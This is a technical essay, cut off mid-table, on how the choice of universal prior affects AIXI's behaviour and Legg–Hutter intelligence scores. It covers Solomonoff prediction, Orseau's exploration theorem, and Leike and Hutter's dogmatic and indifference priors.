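# How the choice of prior determines what universal agents do and how intelligent they score

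## Universal agents, universal priors and the intelligence score

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would behave if it had unlimited computing power and no advance knowledge of its surroundings. Its central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins with a prior, a set of weights over every world that a computer program could describe. It updates these weights as it makes observations and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a reference point for the best that learning and planning could achieve. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends AIXI, using a prior of the same kind, to describe agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's behavior.

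The shorter the program needed to describe a world, the more weight that world gets. But program length depends on the machine that runs the programs, and nobody has found an obvious choice of machine. The choice hardly matters for prediction in the long run, and Hutter at first expected much the same for action. How far conclusions about AIXI apply to ideal agents in general depends on whether he was right.

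### Predicting a sequence

The oldest part of the theory covers only prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data equally well. People choose the one that gives 10 because it is simpler, and Solomonoff's theory expresses this preference for simplicity as a formula.

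The formula needs a measure of simplicity. Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can simulate every other computer, and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long sequence of coin flips almost always has high complexity because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of that length.

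Solomonoff's predictor gives every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. It then predicts the next symbol with the weighted average of all the programs whose output agrees with the data so far. If some program p generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 2 ln 2 · |p| errors, or about 1.4 errors per bit of p, over the whole infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, derives this bound from a more general one. The number of errors is limited because each error means that programs with at least half of the surviving weight gave the wrong symbol, or no symbol at all, and those programs then drop out. Since p never drops out, the total weight can't fall below 2^(−|p|), which limits how many times it can halve.

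What happens if someone picks a different reference machine, U′? Since U′ is universal, some program makes it simulate U. Put that translator in front of any program written for U, and the result runs on U′. Hence

$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + c$$

where c is the length of the translator and does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. It holds in the other direction too, with a translator of its own.

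A small calculation shows why the theorem reassured people. Suppose a 1,000-bit program on U generates a sequence. A predictor built on U then makes at most 1,386 errors on it. If the predictor is built on U′ instead, with a 500-bit translator, the sequence has a program of at most 1,500 bits on U′, and the bound rises to 2,079. The difference of 693 errors stays the same however long the sequence runs. Over the first million symbols, the two bounds correspond to error rates of 0.14 and 0.21 percent. Over the first billion, they come to about 1.4 and 2.1 errors per million symbols.

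The constant can be large. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines, but one can choose a machine whose translator is a billion bits long. The bound is then 1.4 billion errors, which is useless for a predictor that will see only a million symbols. Leike concedes that no guarantee for a finite stretch of data can hold across all machines. Even with a badly chosen machine, the predictor eventually succeeds.

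The same is true of sequences with real randomness, where even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would sometimes be wrong. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) restates Solomonoff's result for this case. The expected squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all steps, is finite. It is at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, plus a constant. Hutter concluded that sequence prediction could be viewed as essentially solved, if limits on computation are ignored.

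### Acting in an environment

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what happens next. To describe this, Hutter used the usual setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The observation and reward together make up a percept, and the history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history. The true environment, μ, is unknown to the agent. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action to take after each history.

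Legg and Hutter illustrate the setting with a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong guess earns nothing. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the policy "always guess 1" wins half the time and "always guess 2" a quarter. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, guessing 2 wins 64 percent of the rounds and guessing 1 only 32 percent. A good agent that does not know the bias would start with 1, watch the coins and switch to 2.

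To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, r_t\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ_t is the discount, the weight the agent places on that step. The most common choice is geometric, γ_t = γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

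The discount can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and stays with it, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step forever. After 100 steps the first has collected 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 steps the totals are 900 and 936. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the first agent has a value of 0.90 and the second 0.21. With γ = 0.999, the second has the higher value, at 0.94.

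The effective horizon is the number of future steps that still matter after the agent discounts later rewards. Under geometric discounting it is constant at roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps for γ = 0.95. It can grow under other discounts, such as when γ_t falls off as 1/t² and the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead. Their 2007 definition avoids choosing a discount by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses an explicit discount again.

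### AIXI

An agent that knew μ could simply work out the policy with the highest value in μ. Hutter's idea was to put a weighted average of all candidate environments in its place. The weights form a universal prior, which assigns some positive weight to every environment in the class of computable environments, with a total of at most 1. The standard choice carries over Solomonoff's weighting:

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

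where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν on the reference machine. Because every weight is positive, the agent rules nothing out before it has seen any evidence. The class is very broad. In Leike and Hutter's version it even includes environments that may stop producing percepts altogether, which one can read as the death of the agent. Their definition also admits any other positive weights with a total of at most 1, so there are a great many universal priors and the program-length formula yields only some of them.

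Averaging the environments with these weights gives the universal mixture, ξ:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu$$

The mixture behaves like an environment itself, in that it assigns a probability to every percept after every history. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave them high probability and away from the rest. AIXI is an agent whose policy has the highest value in this mixture:

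$$\pi_\xi^* = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi$$

To choose an action, AIXI in effect considers each available action, each percept that might follow, each action it could take after that, and so on for as long as the discount gives future rewards weight. It averages over percepts and maximises over its own choices. Because the calculation accounts for how later percepts will change its beliefs, AIXI does experiment, but only when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the immediate loss.

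None of this is computable, because the weights depend on K, which no program can compute for every input. Even given the weights, planning would take far too long.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Hutter's paper of 2000 already ranked agents by their expected reward under the universal weights. Seven years later he and Shane Legg turned the ranking into a number. They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg–Hutter score, Υ, is a policy's value averaged over all computable environments with universal-prior weights:

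$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi$$

The second equality holds because value is linear in the environment, so the average of a policy's values over many environments equals its value in their average. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score if the agent and the score use the same prior. The class of environments includes heaven, which gives reward 1 forever, and hell, which gives reward 0 forever, so every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1.

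Legg and Hutter check the score against some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very high value in the environment that describes chess, but its overall score is very low because that environment carries a small weight and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time, should beat both Deep Blue and an agent that acts purely at random. A longer memory raises the learner's score further, because it can then exploit an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between two actions.

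Another of their examples shows how much the definition depends on the prior. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player "Yes or no?" for each one. A player who says yes keeps the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the stranger shoots whoever says yes. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because on their account intelligence means doing what one would expect to succeed, given good prior assumptions about the world. They take those assumptions from Occam's razor, and the reference machine determines what counts as simple.

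The choice of prior strongly affects both how universal agents behave and how they score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score. Changing the reference machine can move environments into or out of that small group. Even so, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition of intelligence among the closest that researchers have come to a consensus.

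### Why acting differs from predicting

Hutter saw from the start that the error bounds for prediction would not carry over to AIXI unchanged, and he gave two examples. In the first, there are two possible environments and two actions. The agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or hell, and the environments differ only in which action leads where. Whatever an agent does first, if it doesn't know which environment it is in, it will end up in hell in one of the two. This can't happen in sequence prediction, where a wrong guess adds one error but doesn't change the rest of the sequence.

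In his second example, which concerns the speed of learning, one action out of 2²⁰ (about a million) always earns reward 1 and all the others earn 0. About 20 bits are enough to specify the right action. A predictor facing a sequence with a 20-bit program makes at most about 28 errors, but an agent has to try the actions one by one. For any order in which it tries them, there is an environment where the right one comes last, after 1,048,575 failures. The agent's number of errors therefore grows exponentially with program length in the worst case. Hutter did not count this against AIXI, since no other unbiased agent could do better.

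If the true environment is in the class, AIXI learns the value of its own policy, in the sense that the value it expects converges with probability 1 to the value the policy actually has. Leike proves this for every Bayesian agent of this type and calls it on-policy value convergence. The theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, not those it never tries, and this limit bears directly on the choice of machine.

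In the coin game this would do no harm, because the player sees both coins whatever the guess was, and so learns how the other guesses would have done. Most environments reveal less about the actions not taken. Suppose there are two levers and only two possible environments. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull in both environments, while lever B always gives 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the first environment has a 10-bit program on one reference machine and the second has a 20-bit program, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 that B is the better lever. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and the odds are 1 to 1,024. The invariance theorem allows this, because each environment's program length differs by only ten bits between the machines.

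On either machine, a predictor that watched someone else pull B would learn from one payoff which environment it was in. The agent sees B's payoff only if it pulls B itself. On the first machine, it pulls B immediately and earns 1 at every step. On the second, with γ = 0.95, trying B once and then acting on the result has an expected value of about 0.476, against 0.5 for staying with A, so the agent pulls A. Both environments give A's payoff the same probability, so the odds on B don't change and the agent faces the same calculation at the next step. After a million pulls, the odds are still 1 to 1,024, and the agent may be earning only half of what it could, even though it predicts its own rewards perfectly.

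### What theorists claimed for AIXI before 2010

Hutter acknowledged this gap in his 2000 paper. He noted that his convergence proof covered only the actions the agent actually takes, and that AIXI's choices would match those of a fully informed agent only if the mixture also converged for the alternative actions. He added that this convergence fails in some environments of interest. He still expected AIXI to learn every relevant problem in the long run and to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He called the theory parameterless, wrote that the model "(slightly)" depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and considered the horizon its only significant arbitrary choice.

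Over the next few years he proved several results that seemed to support this. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. (A 2015 proof showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments.) AIXI also has the maximal score. And it converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, which Legg and Hutter took as evidence that agents with very high scores are "extremely powerful and general". Legg and Veness still cited this convergence result as one of the score's attractions in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

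That last theorem applies only to classes of environments in which one policy can eventually match the best policy for each member. In ergodic Markov decision processes, which form such a class, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and the agent can recover from any mistake. The class of all computable environments, for which Hutter designed AIXI, does not qualify, as Leike and Hutter point out. The maximal score follows from the definitions and holds only when the agent and the score use the same prior.

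So none of these results compared AIXI on one reference machine with AIXI on another. Invariance theorems existed for Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor, but nobody had one for AIXI. In 2015 Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors under which AIXI follows almost any given policy, which showed that no such theorem can exist for AIXI.

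## Early proofs that a Bayesian agent can stop exploring too soon, 2010 to 2013

The agent that kept pulling lever A knew of only two environments, and its prior favored the wrong one. AIXI can also stop exploring too soon, even though its class contains every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved Hutter's conjecture that in the long run AIXI would do as well, on average, as an agent that knew the true environment. The proof covers any prior that is fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, then defined two versions of long-run success and asked whether any other agent could achieve what AIXI could not.

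### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

An agent that starts out ignorant will make mistakes, but we can fairly expect it to catch up with an informed agent. To define catching up, we measure value partway through a history. V(h_{<t}) is the agent's expected discounted reward from step t onwards, given the history so far, divided by the remaining discount weight. Without the division, every value would shrink to 0 as the discount ran down, and all agents would catch up trivially. V* is the highest value that any policy could still reach from that history.

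A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same gap vanishes on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

When chance is involved, the convergence must happen with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

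Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose odds never change. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so the best possible value is 2/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's probability of pulling the better arm to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls that go to the better arm approach 1. An agent that has settled on the better arm but returns to the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 such returns in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. But with γ = 0.9, each return lowers the value at that step by about 0.033, and this loss never shrinks, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

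Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that has entered hell therefore counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better there.

Lattimore and Hutter recall the conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, while Meulemans and colleagues give the strong form. The difference doesn't matter much here, because strong optimality implies weak optimality and AIXI has neither.

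### An agent that gives up

Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show why an agent that plans perfectly might stop exploring. Action 0 gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action 1 gives either 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to the case where action 1 gives 0 forever. It divides the other half among the possible starting steps, with probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) for step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

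At step 0, trying action 1 is a good bet. There is a 1/4 chance that it pays 1 now and forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

against 0.5 for never trying. So the agent explores.

Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This eliminates every starting step up to 100, and Bayes' rule moves "never" up to a probability of 102/103. Suppose, generously, that in all the remaining cases the next try would bring a reward of 1 at once and forever. Trying again would still be worth at most

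$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

and the agent can have 0.5 by staying put. As with the two levers, staying put teaches the agent nothing about the other action, so the odds stay at 102 to 1 and it never tries again. If action 1 in fact starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will earn 1/2 per step for the rest of time when it could have had 1.

After a failed try at step m, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is 1/(m+3). By the same bound, any failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration for good when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.999, the corresponding step is 999. A higher γ makes this step later, but there is such a step for every γ below 1.

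The agent's reasoning is sound. It puts the probability that it is missing out at 1 in 103 and chooses not to sacrifice reward to check again.

### Orseau's theorem

The example uses a prior chosen for easy arithmetic, and a different prior might keep the agent exploring for longer. But Orseau's theorem shows that no universal prior makes AIXI explore enough in every computable environment, even though such a prior gives positive weight to a great many possible changes. For any universal prior, there is a computable environment in which AIXI falls short of the best value by 1/2 at every step from some point on. Its average shortfall therefore also tends to 1/2, so it fails even the weak test.

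The proof needs an environment, μ, in which exploring loses the agent more and more reward as time goes on. The agent has two actions, staying and leaving. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Leaving starts a detour that gives no reward and returns the agent to where it was. A detour that begins at step t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. With γ = 0.9, a detour lasts 44 steps if it begins at step 100, 66 steps if it begins at step 1,000 and 132 steps if it begins at step 1,000,000. These lengths are computable as long as the discount is, so μ belongs to AIXI's class.

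Suppose that AIXI, acting in μ, leaves infinitely often. Each time it leaves, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, because nearly all the discount weight falls on the detour. By on-policy value convergence, the value AIXI expects approaches the true value of its policy, so at the steps where it leaves, the value it expects must also tend to 0.

But AIXI gave μ a positive prior weight, w_μ. Because μ is deterministic, it assigns probability 1 to everything AIXI sees while acting in it, so Bayes' rule never lowers its weight. Staying forever in μ has value 1/2, so AIXI always expects at least w_μ/2 from staying, whatever it believes about the other environments. Once the expected value of leaving drops below w_μ/2, AIXI will not leave, because it maximises expected value. This contradicts the assumption that it leaves infinitely often, so there is some step t₀ after which AIXI stays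 forever.

The last step of the proof defines an environment ν that is identical to μ up to t₀, but where leaving gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI has the same history in ν as in μ, so it takes the same actions. It therefore stays and receives 1/2 at every step, when it could receive 1 by leaving.

The argument works for every prior because the detours grow. If μ has a 20-bit program, then w_μ/2 is 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million, and a detour whose value stays fixed might never bring AIXI's expected value below that threshold. If the detour's value falls as 1/t, it eventually drops below any positive threshold, and AIXI's expected value would do so here after roughly 2.1 million steps, provided that its estimates were accurate by then.

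Orseau named this the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, restates the theorem as the agent eventually deciding that its policy is good enough and that the expected payoff does not justify more exploration. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

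Orseau's journal version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), maintains that AIXI's behavior is "still the most rational one" even where it is suboptimal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Orseau's theorem is consistent with this, but it shows that an agent with the highest expected reward will not necessarily find the best policy for its environment, even given enough time.

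### Could another agent do better?

Lattimore and Hutter showed that, under any computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments, and so none is in any larger class. Their proof also relies on two environments that the agent cannot tell apart.

In the first environment, action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. Take γ = 0.9. Three downs in a row account for 27 percent of the discount weight, so an agent starting such a run has a value of at most 0.36, when 0.5 is possible. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never plays down three times in a row. The second environment is identical until T, but after that a third consecutive down gives a reward of 1, as does every later down. The agent never discovers this, so its value is at most 0.5, while always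 playing down has a value of 0.81. The same argument works for other discounts with a different run length, and the gap is always at least 1/4.

So a strongly optimal agent must eventually give up long explorations, and after that the environment can change without the agent noticing. The argument depends on T being a fixed step, which is true when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that an agent that explores at random can be strongly optimal for bounded horizons.

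Weak optimality allows an agent to explore forever, but whether that is enough to achieve it depends on the discount. Under geometric discounting the effective horizon is constant, so fairly short explorations can reveal everything that matters. Lattimore and Hutter described an agent that has a list of environments and usually acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the true one. But at each step n, it begins a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts about log n steps. In the first million steps, the expected number of bursts is about 14, and none lasts much longer than 20 steps. Bursts keep occurring and eventually last longer than the horizon. If the agent's current model leads it to miss a better policy, some burst will eventually match that policy's actions by chance and show that the model is wrong. With probability 1, this agent is weakly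 asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

Every deterministic policy fails the weak test under a discount of 1/(k(k+1)), which makes the effective horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Suppose that up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but that down might start to give 1, only after an agent of age t has played it without a break until age 2t. An agent that keeps running this test uses half of its life so far on each attempt. Its average value repeatedly drops at least 1/64 below the best possible, so the average loss never converges to zero. An agent that stops testing has a value of at most 1/2 in the environment where the test would have succeeded, while always playing down has a value of at least 5/8 there. Legg and Hutter avoided discounting in 2007 by capping total reward at 1, but Lattimore and Hutter note that under this cap their own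 positive result disappears and their negative ones remain.

Computable deterministic agents fail under every discount. For any such agent, there is an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the program would not take, so the agent gets 0 forever. Lattimore and Hutter did not think this very worrying in practice, since such an environment has to be adversarial and about as complex as the agent. The result doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't computable.

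Under geometric discounting, an agent that explores in random bursts is weakly asymptotically optimal, but AIXI is not. This is consistent with Hutter's earlier theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever some general agent can, because the theorem requires more than asymptotic optimality. It requires some policy to approach the best value after every possible history, including histories that policy would never have produced. The agent with random bursts does not meet this condition, since it succeeds only by choosing its own actions and doing its own exploring, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI converges.

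### What the theorem left open

Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior, but for each one it establishes a shortfall only in some environments. These environments are built to change just after the step at which AIXI with that prior stops exploring. The loss also comes late, so discounting can make it very small. With γ = 0.9 and a change at step 100, the missed reward lowers the value measured from the start by roughly 0.00001, so an agent with this defect may still get an excellent Legg–Hutter score.

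The tailored environments are also unlike most of the problems people study. Bandits and finite Markov decision processes don't change their rules partway through, and in sequence prediction the agent's guesses don't affect what comes next. Because AIXI does not succeed in all computable environments, Leike and Hutter considered it natural to ask whether it at least succeeds in every bandit, every Markov decision process or every prediction task. Orseau's proof does not rule this out. An AIXI that tried both arms of a bandit fairly and for a long time before settling on one would still be consistent with his theorem, and it would usually settle on the better arm.

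## The 2015 proofs that a prior can dictate an agent's behavior

At the Conference on Learning Theory in July 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can fail even in ordinary environments, including bandits, Markov decision processes and prediction tasks. Orseau had taken AIXI's prior as given and looked for an environment where it fails. Leike and Hutter instead started from a policy, however bad, and constructed a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

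### Adding weight to one environment

Since a universal prior needs only positive weights that total at most 1, one can move weight around freely, and Leike and Hutter state this as a lemma. Take any universal mixture ξ and any environment ρ in the class, and choose fractions q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 that add up to at most 1. Then

$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is also a universal mixture. The proof takes one line. Each environment keeps q times its old weight, which is still positive, ρ gets an extra q′, and the total is at most q + q′.

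A prior can put 99.9 percent of its weight on any single environment and still be universal. Every other environment then keeps a thousandth of its old weight, as if its program were about ten bits longer. This hardly matters for a predictor, whose error bound rises by about 14 errors over an infinite sequence. But an agent may never recover, because the favored environment can discourage it from collecting evidence.

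The lemma also allows ρ to be a modified copy of ξ. The class includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and ξ is one of them if a program can approximate the prior's weights in the same way.

### The dogmatic prior

Choose any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. If the agent ever takes a different action, ν sends it to hell: from that step on, every percept is a blank observation with reward 0. As a formula, the probability of percepts e₁ to e_t after actions a₁ to a_t is

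$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} \xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) & \text{if every action follows } \pi,\\ \xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k}) & \text{if the first departure is at step } k \text{ and all percepts from } k \text{ on are blank with reward } 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since π is computable and ξ belongs to the class, ν belongs to it too. By the lemma, the following is a universal mixture for any small computable ε:

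$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow π as if it were an ideology. They prove that if an agent using ξ′ has followed π so far, and the value of continuing with π is above ε under the ordinary mixture ξ, then π's next action is the only optimal one for that agent.

The proof first works out how strongly the agent believes in ν after a history h of obedience. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is its share of the total probability that ξ′ gives to h:

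$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The middle step can replace ν(h) with ξ(h) because the two are equal while the agent obeys. The probability of h then cancels, so the result is the same for every such history, whatever its length.

With ε = 0.01, the odds on ν start at 100 to 1. While the agent obeys, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does. If ξ gives the next percept a probability of 0.7, so does ν, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million percepts. Only disobedience could change them. After a disobedient action, ν allows just one percept, and any other would immediately reduce its weight to zero, so the agent could find out that it was wrong by disobeying once.

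The rest of the proof compares the value of obeying with the value of departing. Under obedience the two parts of the mixture agree, so the agent expects whatever ξ alone would predict:

$$V_{\xi'}^{\pi}(h) = V_{\xi}^{\pi}(h)$$

A departure is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

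For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099. It holds even if the ordinary part of the mixture assigns probability 1 to reaching heaven by departing from π. The agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, although another policy might earn a hundred times as much.

It matters that ν copies ξ exactly. *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a 2015 discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, began with a simpler example, in which the feared environment gives a fixed small reward for always outputting 0. One commenter objected that an agent would soon drop this belief, since the real world would not give that exact reward. The commenter proposed instead that the feared environment return whatever the standard prior would predict for an AIXI that keeps outputting "I am stupid", and give reward 0 forever after any other output. No percept can then be evidence against this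 environment while the agent keeps repeating that output.

### When the agent stops obeying

An agent with a dogmatic prior gives up π when it expects almost no reward from following π, because it then has little to lose. Someone who wanted to stop the agent from outputting "I am stupid" could withhold all reward until the agent's expectations fell below the threshold ε. The same commenter pointed out that this may be impossible if ε is small enough, because an occasional stray reward, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, could keep expectations above ε.

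In a deterministic environment, one can calculate an ε small enough that the agent follows π forever. Suppose that lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, lever B always gives 1, and this environment has a 20-bit program. Let π be "always pull A". The environment's weight in ξ starts at 2⁻²⁰ and, as in Orseau's proof, never falls, so the value of π under ξ is always at least 2⁻²⁰ × 0.5, or about one in two million. If ε is one in four million, the agent never pulls lever B. A much larger ε would usually be enough, since the value the agent expects soon approaches the 0.5 it receives.

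Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the agent is making a mistake. If hell really is that likely, they argued, obeying is the right choice, and every reasoner has to start from some prior. Others replied that hell is likely here only because of the choice of programming language, and that a preference for short programs can't rule such a language out. Both points are correct. AIXI correctly maximises expected reward under the dogmatic prior, so the problem is the prior, which still meets the definition of a universal prior.

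One participant proposed a training phase in which operators override the agent's controls to make it try other actions. This would work against the prior above, since a single harmless departure rules out ν. But the prior could just as easily include an environment that punishes only departures made after training ends. Another participant raised a similar objection, describing an environment indistinguishable from ours except that blowing up the sun has wonderful consequences, and no training phase would correct an agent that believed in it.

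In his thesis, Leike reworked the construction so that ξ no longer needs to be in the class. He pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends it to hell if it ever deviates. The twins get 1 − ε of the total weight, in the same proportions as the originals, and the remaining ε is spread as before. An agent that obeys can't tell an environment from its twin, so with ε = 0.01 it stays 99 percent confident that disobedience leads to hell. This version extends the result to Bayesian agents with much narrower classes than AIXI's, provided the class contains the twins. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still cited the dogmatic prior as the notable example of a prior that stops AIXI from converging to optimal behavior.

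### Imitating any computable policy

The theorem has a threshold, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXI will follow π in an environment where π earns nothing. Leike and Hutter use discounting to address this in a corollary. They prove that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, including those outside the class, which no program could describe.

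The proof uses a number of steps k after which so little discount weight remains that later rewards can change the value by less than ε. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, k = 90 is enough. The proof also needs a dogmatic prior whose threshold is so low that the agent obeys throughout those first k steps, whatever happens to it. Such a threshold exists because there are only finitely many histories of up to k steps and the expected future reward under ξ is always above zero.

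The last claim is easy to check when there are only two possible percepts. For any sequence of 90 percepts, some environment produces that sequence regardless of the agent's actions and then gives reward 1 forever. Its program needs 90 bits for the sequence, plus some fixed overhead. So after any such history, the value of π under ξ is at least about 2⁻⁹⁰ times a fixed factor less than 1, and a threshold below that works for all these histories. With such a threshold, AIXI takes the same first 90 actions as π in every environment, and its later actions have almost no effect on its value.

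The policy π can do nothing, seek the lowest rewards it can find, or perform very well, because the construction works however good or bad π is. This is why scores that depend on a universal prior are so easy to manipulate.

The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, one that gives no weight to anything after some step m. A low enough threshold then covers the agent's whole life. For every policy, there is a universal prior under which only that policy's actions are optimal throughout that life. The policy doesn't have to be computable in general, because its choices over a finite lifetime fit in a finite table.

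### The indifference prior

If the agent's lifetime is finite, there is also a single universal prior under which every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call it the indifference prior and construct it by changing the reference machine directly.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent lives for m steps. Let U be an ordinary reference machine, which takes a program and the agent's actions and outputs percepts. On the new machine U′, every program begins with an extra string s of m bits. I call s the pad, as in cryptography, where a pad is a string used to scramble another.

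 The machine compares the pad with the agent's actions bit by bit and flips each action where the pad has a 1, an operation that programmers call xor. It then runs the rest of the program on U with the scrambled actions:

$$U'(s\,p,\; a_{1:m}) = U(p,\; a_{1:m}\ \text{xor}\ s)$$

For a lifetime of two steps there are four possible pads. Here is what U receives if the agent plays 0 then 1, and if it plays 1 twice:

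| Pad | Agent plays 01 | Agent plays 11 |
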